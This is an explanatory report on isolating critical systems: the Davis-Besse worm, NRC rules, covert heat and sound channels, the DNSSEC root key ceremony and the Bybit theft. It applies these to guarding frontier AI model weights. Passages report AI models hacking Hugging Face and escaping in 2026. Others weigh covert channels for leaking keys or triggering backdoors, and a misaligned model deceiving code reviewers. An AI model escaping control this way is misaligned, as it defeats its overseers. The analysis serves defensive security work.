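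NRC (2003), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reactor operators, describes the failures. The display of the reactor's most important safety readings was unavailable by 4:50 p.m. and stayed that way for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed by 5:13 p.m. and was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

The plant's staff had believed that a firewall protected the network, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The firewall blocked the kind of traffic that Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had a leased data line that bypassed it. The worm infected a server at the consultant's firm, crossed this line into FirstEnergy's corporate network and spread from there to the plant.

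Two earlier warnings should have prevented the infection. In February 2002 an NRC order had alerted operators to outside connections that bypass their defences, but FirstEnergy's IT department handled the order without telling the engineers who ran the plant's computers. The engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the infection.

The worm did little harm. It didn't affect the systems that control and protect the reactor, and the safety display had an analogue backup that still worked. CBS News reports that operators use both failed systems to monitor temperature and pressure during accidents, but that neither formally counts as safety equipment. The reactor also had no fuel, and the plant had been shut for almost a year because workers had found a hole in the reactor's steel lid.

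This did not reassure Edward Markey, a congressman who questioned the NRC about the incident. "Future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants," Markey (2003) wrote. The NRC had told him that FirstEnergy hadn't broken any of the agency's requirements, and he asked whether the requirements were therefore inadequate.

Davis-Besse did not have an air gap, since its plant network was linked to the corporate one. But the same mistake, failing to record a supplier's line, can defeat an air gap, because the people responsible for the network will wrongly believe it is isolated. Something similar happened in 2026, when the security company Irregular wrongly thought its tests of AI models were offline.

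FirstEnergy's fixes were mostly simple. It put a firewall between the plant and the corporate network, installed Microsoft's update and set up a process for reviewing later ones. It also required staff to document every outside connection to its internal networks.

### The American rules

OODA Loop (2003) reports that NRC regulations already required safety systems to be isolated or able only to send data. The NRC added confidential security orders after the 2001 terrorist attacks and issued a permanent cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in 2009.

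The rule protects computers used for reactor safety, physical security and emergency response, along with any supporting equipment whose failure would affect them. It does not require an air gap. The current text, eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires several layers of defence, and training for both staff and contractors. Operators must also assess any change to a protected system before they make it.

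Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one way to comply. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the current version, and a draft with the same title (2022) sets out the design, which arranges a plant's computers in five concentric levels. Level 4, the innermost, holds the systems most important to safety and security.

Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers that this be enforced with hardware, such as a data diode. A diode between the corporate and plant networks would have stopped Slammer at Davis-Besse, provided no other connection bypassed it.

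Under the guide, operators should look for such lines by tracing every connection from each critical device to its end, on foot where practical. An electronic scan is acceptable where staff can't follow a cable all the way. Operators should resolve any undocumented link they find.

The NRC warns that a diode is not enough, because an attacker can bypass it through portable media, wireless equipment, a compromised supplier or physical access to the building. An outward-pointing diode also increases reliance on portable media, since updates can no longer arrive over the network. The guide says operators must check that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way.

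Those checks would probably not have stopped Stuxnet, because no security company knew about it when it arrived. The guide therefore also asks for ways to detect an unauthorised change to a critical device and restore normal operation before the change does damage. Operators need written rules for how staff receive, store, reuse and destroy storage media.

### What the rules cost operators

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the United States has 55 operating nuclear power plants, whose critical systems are isolated from the internet. One plant based its security plan on the NRC's guide, and the other 54 used an industry template. The guide and the template each list 147 controls.

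Operators have long complained about how many devices they must protect. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the NRC to limit the rule to equipment that could directly damage the reactor core, allow sabotage of spent fuel or trigger an emergency shutdown. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021) recounts the institute's argument that plants were spending time and money on "hundreds to thousands" of devices, most of which had no direct connection to sabotage. The institute's examples included fax machines, pagers and calculators.

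The NRC refused after seven years. It agreed that some of these devices may not need protection, but said an attack on a minor system could indirectly lead to sabotage. Each operator has to work out which devices matter at its own site, so much of the expense comes from analysing equipment that may turn out not to need protection.

Inspections add to the work. The first request for documents should go out about four months before the inspectors arrive. In a survey by the Inspector General, 9 of the 11 operators who answered said this request covered unnecessary or redundant information. On site, two inspectors spend about 35 hours each checking the plant.

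Inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, or roughly three per inspection. Some operators blamed unclear guidance and inspectors who interpreted it differently, so the deficiencies may not all have been weaknesses an attacker could have used. Still, isolation seems to take constant maintenance, even at plants with years of practice.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to relax its security rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would cut roughly 28 of the 147 controls in its guide, or about 19%. The agency expects the whole package to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. That estimate also covers matters such as drug tests and guards' equipment, so it doesn't show the cost of cybersecurity or, more narrowly, of isolation.

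One proposed change would relax an actual air gap. Plants may currently process certain sensitive security information only on standalone computers. The NRC now calls this a "significant burden", especially for companies designing new reactors, and would let staff view the information over a network with suitable protections. It argues that cybersecurity has improved and that the current rule treats unclassified information too much like classified information.

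The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) accuses the NRC of weakening protection just to save reactor owners money. The criticism applies to the package as a whole, and it is hard to judge from the public record whether plants could safely do without the 28 controls.

The record of incidents is not much help either. No plant has ever filed a report under the NRC's special 2015 rule for cyberattacks, but plants have reported cyber incidents under the general rules for safety and security events.

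### Messages through heat

Both the worm and the malware needed a cable or a person to carry them. In September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested on a podcast that an AI model might need neither. He was "not convinced" air-gapping computers would be enough to contain a model, because academic studies had shown that two disconnected machines could communicate through heat.

Dellinger (2026, *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*) thinks Brown was referring to a 2015 Israeli experiment. In it, Guri (2015, *BitWhisper*) measured rates of 1 to 8 bits an hour between computers up to 40 centimetres apart. Both computers already had to be running malware written for the purpose.

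Other covert channels are faster. *PowerHammer* (2018) cites a 2013 experiment with sound that reached 20 bits per second over 19 metres, but the experiment needed equipment that many secure sites leave out of their computers. The table shows how long each channel would need at its best rate, assuming no errors and eight bits per character.

| Secret | Size | Heat, 8 bits per hour | Sound, 20 bits per second |
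|---|---|---|---|
| 12-character password | 96 bits | 12 hours | 5 seconds |
| Cryptographic key | 256 bits | 32 hours | 13 seconds |
| Ten short lines of code | 3,200 bits | 17 days | under 3 minutes |
| A trillion one-byte weights | 8 trillion bits | 114 million years | about 12,700 years |

Heat is too slow a channel for stealing a frontier model's weights. Even if an AI found a way to make it a thousand times faster, copying the weights would take about 114,000 years, and copying a version compressed to a tenth of the size would take more than 11,000. Network links and drives are a much greater risk to the weights.

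A developer can't rule out heat as a way to leak small secrets, such as keys and passwords, just because it is slow. A machine that runs all year has time to spend 32 hours leaking a key, or about 11 days at the slowest measured rate. *BeatCoin* (2018), which compares ways to leak keys from offline cryptocurrency wallets, considers heat less relevant because it is so slow, and a thief would presumably use a faster channel if one were available.

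A small secret can also give access to a large one. If a courier loses an encrypted drive containing a model's weights, whoever has it needs only the key to read them, and the key could leak through a slow channel. The developer should keep the key away from any machine that might leak it and, if a drive goes missing, stop using its key for anything else.

Short research ideas fall in between, though memorising ten lines of code is much quicker than leaking them through heat. The heat channel can also carry messages inward, and Guri notes that it is fast enough for brief commands. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in a model, a few bits might be enough to trigger it.

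The short range is probably a better defence than the low speed. To get a secret out of the building, an attacker needs a receiving computer that is connected to the outside and sits within 40 centimetres of the sender. A developer can prevent this by keeping connected equipment out of the room. Sound travels further, which is one reason the SL5 draft bans microphones from its secure rooms instead of relying on distance alone.

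Dellinger's main objection is that OpenAI had a more urgent problem. Brown said in the same interview that the company had not been monitoring the written reasoning of the models that hacked Hugging Face, and that doing so would have stopped them immediately. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training, evaluation and deployment of its frontier models. Brown argued more broadly that a developer shouldn't rely on any single technique. That is sensible, and the plants' experience supports it better than the heat experiment does.

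### How an AI cluster differs from a power plant

The American rules depend on plants changing slowly. NRC inspectors say most plants' security programmes have hardly changed since 2021, and from 2026 the agency will inspect each plant every three years instead of every two. A diagram of a plant's network can stay accurate for much of the time between inspections. At a frontier AI company, thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments, so a similar diagram of its software could be out of date the next day.

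A cluster's wiring changes less often than its software, so a developer could still copy the practice of tracing cables. This would be most useful on an air-gapped network, where any cable that leaves the building is a mistake. On a network like OpenAI's, which relies on firewalls and permissions, changing a setting can turn a harmless-looking cable into a route to the internet.

An AI developer would find it much harder to copy the practice of assessing every change before making it. A power plant can wait for an engineer to review an update to a pump controller, but a researcher who changes an experiment several times a day can't work that way unless the developer automates most of the review or restricts it to a small part of the system. The SL5 draft takes the second approach by requiring signed code only in the enclaves that hold the weights.

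A plant and an AI developer also need protection in different directions. The plant's diodes let data out freely because its readings are not very secret. A developer would need to limit outgoing data as well, as the SL5 draft does. The developer would still have to bring in far more material than a plant, and terabytes of training data are harder to check than an occasional software update.

Recovery is also different, because a developer can't get a model's weights back once someone has copied them. Operators at Davis-Besse could use an analogue backup until the computers worked again, and Iran replaced its broken centrifuges.

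Finally, a plant's control software doesn't look for a way out. Slammer found the consultant's line by sending copies of itself at random. A capable model can read configuration files, test services in turn and remember what it learns, so it's more likely to find an undocumented connection. OpenAI's model did roughly this when it escaped in September 2026.

A site that only runs finished models, like the one RAND has proposed, would be the closest match to an industrial plant. Inspectors could check it against a design that stays the same for months. But somebody would still have to carry in each new model, and the checks on that delivery would have to catch a threat as unfamiliar as Stuxnet was in 2009.

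## Offline signing keys: the internet's root key and the Bybit theft

A signing key is much easier to isolate than a power plant, because it is a short piece of data that its owner may need only a few times a year. The owner uses a private number to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can use the matching public number to check that the signature belongs to exactly that message.

Anyone who copies a private signing key can sign anything in the owner's name, and the forgeries will pass signature verification. Storm-0558 did this with a Microsoft key. If the key stays on a machine with no network connection, a remote thief can't read it.

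Owners of valuable keys usually keep them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it to sign messages without revealing it. *Signing the root in public* (2025), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that such a device can destroy its key if it detects tampering.

### The key at the top of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its original design gave computers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker could send people to a false site. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that computers can check. They check the key of example.org against a record signed by the operator of .org, and the key of .org against the root zone, the master list of endings such as .org and .uk. They check the root zone itself using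 the root key. A thief who had the root key and could intercept someone's DNS traffic could forge answers for any name.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, has its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manage the root key under the older name IANA. The American company Verisign maintains the root zone and signs it day to day with a separate working key. The root key can stay offline during this work because it only has to sign Verisign's working keys.

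The drawback of this arrangement, according to NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, is that signatures expire, so people have to gather regularly at the isolated device to make new ones. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists every such meeting, usually four a year.

### Seven people and an offline laptop

The ceremonies alternate between Culpeper in Virginia and El Segundo in California. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) describes a secure room containing a metal cage with two safes inside. One safe holds the hardware security modules, each sealed in a bag that shows if anyone has opened it. The other holds safe deposit boxes containing the credentials that activate the modules.

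PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people to use the key:

- a ceremony administrator and an internal witness, who can enter the cage only together
- two safe controllers, each of whom knows the combination of one safe
- three of the site's seven crypto officers, whose physical keys open the deposit boxes

The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community and don't work for ICANN, PTI or Verisign, so ICANN's staff can't normally use the key without them.

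PTI chose these numbers so that the chance of a dishonest group filling all the roles would be below one in a million, assuming 5% of trusted people are dishonest. With two people available for each of the four staff posts, the chance is about one in three million, but if 20% were dishonest, it would be about one in 400. The calculation also assumes each person's honesty is independent of the others', but a spy agency would pick out the people it needed and try to corrupt them one by one.

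IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the signing itself, which goes roughly like this:

1. Verisign sends a file with the working keys it wants signed for the next quarter. IANA's staff compute a hash, which works like a checksum, and confirm it with Verisign by another route, such as a phone call.
2. At the ceremony, the staff start a laptop that has no network connection and activate a hardware security module with the officers' credentials.
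3. They load Verisign's file from a portable drive. Either a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the hash, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the software checks that the file follows from the previous quarter's.
4. The module signs the keys. The staff copy the signatures to a portable drive, switch the module off and later send the signatures to Verisign.

Each ceremony normally covers nine periods of about ten days. The staff must hold it at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves some time to fix problems.

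Anyone can watch the ceremonies in which the root key is used. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) covers the latest one, held in Culpeper on 12 November. Besides the recorded broadcast, IANA published the script, footage from three audit cameras, the laptop's operating system and the signing logs. The ceremony was scheduled for four and a half hours, but the four signing runs all began within 15 minutes of each other. Most of the remaining time presumably went on opening safes, checking seals and following the script.

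IANA (2026) also reports that auditors have found no exceptions in sixteen consecutive audits of the root key. This is good evidence that the staff follow their rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would stop a determined state.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, routine maintenance revealed a fault that prevented access to one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) assured the public that the safe's contents were not at risk. Kim Davies, who heads PTI, told participants in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the ceremony might move to the replica site in Culpeper.

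A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that by 15 February the safe was open and workers were fitting a new lock. The ceremony took place three days late, but internet users noticed nothing because its signatures were for the quarter starting on 1 April.

The pandemic was a harder test because it affected both sites at once. Domain Incite (2020) explained that DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July if nobody made new signatures. Networks that check signatures might then have been unable to find websites with genuine names.

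ICANN moved the April 2020 ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and kept attendance to a minimum. Four of the outside representatives sent their deposit box keys to the staff, who stood in for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The staff produced signatures covering nine months instead of three. They did the same in February 2021, and held only two ceremonies a year in 2020 and 2021.

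This kept the system running but weakened one of its main protections. The outsiders' keys are supposed to stop the staff from acting alone, and for a while the staff held enough of those keys to act alone. Remote viewers could still see what happened at the ceremony. Signing further ahead also left more unused signatures to look after. An isolated system needs an emergency procedure of this sort, but it will usually be less secure than the normal one.

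### The key change of October 2026

ICANN first replaced the root key in 2018 and meant to do so every three years. It blames the delay that followed partly on the pandemic and partly on a change of hardware. Staff generated a replacement key in April 2023 but never put it into service. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the manufacturer of its hardware security modules had decided to stop making them, so ICANN chose a different model and planned a new key to go with it.

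A device that never reveals its key protects the key from thieves, but it can also tie the owner to one manufacturer's equipment, a less obvious drawback of isolation. A developer that kept its most important keys this way would need to plan for when nobody repairs the devices any more.

The staff generated the current key in April 2024 and brought it to the second site that July. To move a key between sites, they encrypt it and send it with couriers, who should not travel together. ICANN published the public half of the current key on 11 January 2025. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can accept the key automatically after detecting it for 30 days. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their status had accepted it.

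The switch was due on 11 October 2026. Staff could not easily go back to the safe that day if something broke, so they had prepared for several outcomes. The records published with IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (August 2026) include separate signing logs for going ahead with the change, extending the old arrangement and backing out.

The switch went ahead on time. ICANN announced on 15 October that it was complete, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. ICANN was still looking into reports that some systems had been affected. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, after which it can't simply switch back. IANA plans to delete the old key that April and generate the next one a day later.

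The change therefore came roughly five years later than the original schedule implied. The delay did no visible harm, since there is no sign that anyone had stolen the old key. If someone had, ICANN would have needed to replace it much faster than it did, as 21 months passed between publishing the new key and using it.

### How thieves emptied Bybit's wallet without its keys

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, also kept important signing keys off the internet. These keys controlled a "cold wallet" holding ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The wallet was a program on Ethereum, made by the company Safe, that moved money only after several people at Bybit had signed. Each used a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps a private key inside it, much as a hardware security module does.

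On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff set up a routine transfer from this wallet to one they used for daily business. The signers opened Safe's website, saw the transfer they expected, and approved it. But their devices signed an instruction to replace the wallet's program with one written by thieves. The thieves then took about 400,000 ether and some related tokens, worth roughly $1.5 billion.

Two security companies that Bybit hired, Sygnia and Verichains, traced the deception to Safe's website. Together with Safe's own inquiry, their reports give this sequence:

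1. Early in February, the hackers compromised the computer of a Safe developer. They used the developer's active login sessions to get into Safe's account on Amazon's cloud.
2. On 19 February they altered a file of JavaScript, the code that runs a web page in the user's browser. The new code did nothing unusual for most customers and waited for Bybit's wallet.
3. Two days later, when Bybit's signers used the page, the code swapped the transaction just before it reached their devices. The page went on showing the harmless one.
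4. Within about two minutes of the theft, the hackers put a clean version of the file back.

Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. On 26 February the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and called the hacking activity TraderTraitor. It warned that the thieves were already converting the money into bitcoin and other currencies and spreading it across thousands of addresses.

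Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. He said the web address was correct and the page showed the right destination. The hardware wallets received the real transaction but displayed it as technical data that few people can read. A signer could have caught the swap by working out the expected data on a separate computer and comparing it with the wallet's display, but doing this for every routine transfer is tedious.

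Isolation protected the keys from being copied, but their owners relied on a connected system to see what they were approving, so they could still be tricked into misusing the keys. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers looked at the same website and the hackers had to deceive only that one system.

Keeping the keys offline did hinder the thieves. Without copies of the keys, they could not move the money whenever they liked, so they had to wait for Bybit to make a transfer and had one chance to slip in their own instruction. They succeeded, and that instruction gave them lasting control of the wallet. Bybit could have limited the loss by keeping less money in each wallet, or by using a wallet that delayed any change to its own program for a day or two.

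### Why the same trick would be harder at a root ceremony

The root ceremony's laptop has no connection through which someone could change its software on the day of the ceremony. The staff test new equipment beforehand, on camera, and outsiders can inspect the published operating system. Reading out the hash also lets the participants check Verisign's request without relying on how the file reached them, a step that Bybit's signers did not have in their routine.

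Requests to sign with the root key are also more predictable than the transfers Bybit's staff approved, which differed in size and destination. Every quarter the participants sign a few of Verisign's keys in the same format, so an instruction to do anything else would stand out.

Some risk remains. If hackers altered the request inside Verisign before anyone computed the hash, the phone call would only confirm the altered version. A flaw in the laptop's software could mislead everyone in the room, much as Safe's website misled Bybit. But a bad signature would do less lasting damage than a bad Ethereum payment, because each signature is valid for only 21 days and nobody can reverse a completed payment.

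Isolation would also not help if somebody broke the mathematics behind the signatures, because an attacker could then forge them from the public key without opening the safes.

### Why model weights are harder to protect than keys

| | Root key | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | a few thousand bits | 8 trillion bits for a trillion one-byte weights |
| Use | usually four afternoons a year | more or less constant |
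| What goes in | one request in a known format | questions, code and data of almost any kind |
| What comes out | signatures that software can check | text and code that nobody can fully check |

A small device can do all the computing a signature needs, so the root key never has to leave its module in readable form. A frontier model needs many powerful chips, and its weights have to stay in the chips' memory while it runs. Because the model is in use almost constantly, developers can't lock the weights in a safe between uses.

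Outputs are also a bigger problem for weights than for keys. A model's answers can leak parts of its weights, whereas a properly made signature gives a thief no practical help in working out the key. People at the root ceremony can inspect everything that leaves the room, but a developer has to let out so much material that people can check only a sample.

Developers could still use something like the root ceremony for the small secrets that protect the weights, such as the keys that decrypt them or authorise code to run on them. A full ceremony for every approval would be far too slow. Seven people for four and a half hours is about 32 hours of work, so approving 20 programs a day one at a time would keep about 80 people busy full-time. The root ceremony saves effort by signing a whole quarter's keys at once, but researchers can't know in January what code they will want to run in March.

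A better approach would be to copy the division between the root key and Verisign's working keys. A developer could keep a master key offline and use it a few times a year to authorise working keys for everyday approvals. If someone stole or misused a working key, the developer could cancel it without replacing the master key. Most of the danger would then lie with the working keys, because staff would face Bybit's problem many times a day when using them.

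The SL5 draft requires two people to approve operations on the weights. That protects against one dishonest employee, but both people might read the request on terminals that run the same software. An intruder who altered that software could get two honest people to approve a harmful program. A misaligned model could do the same if the company used it both to write the code and to summarise it for the reviewers.

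An air gap makes it harder for an outsider to tamper with those terminals, but does little to stop a model already inside from doing so. A separate, very simple device that shows exactly what each person is about to sign would help more. It would work best for requests that people can understand at a glance, such as permission to copy a named file to a named machine. If the request covered ten thousand lines of new training code, reviewers might miss a harmful line even if the device displayed all of them correctly.

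Misuse of a model can also be easier to stop than theft. A spy who breaks into a developer's network and queries its best model keeps the answers but loses access once the developer notices and closes the account, whereas a spy who has copied the weights can keep querying the model for as long as it is useful. A developer therefore still has good reason to make copying hard, even if it can't rule out misuse.
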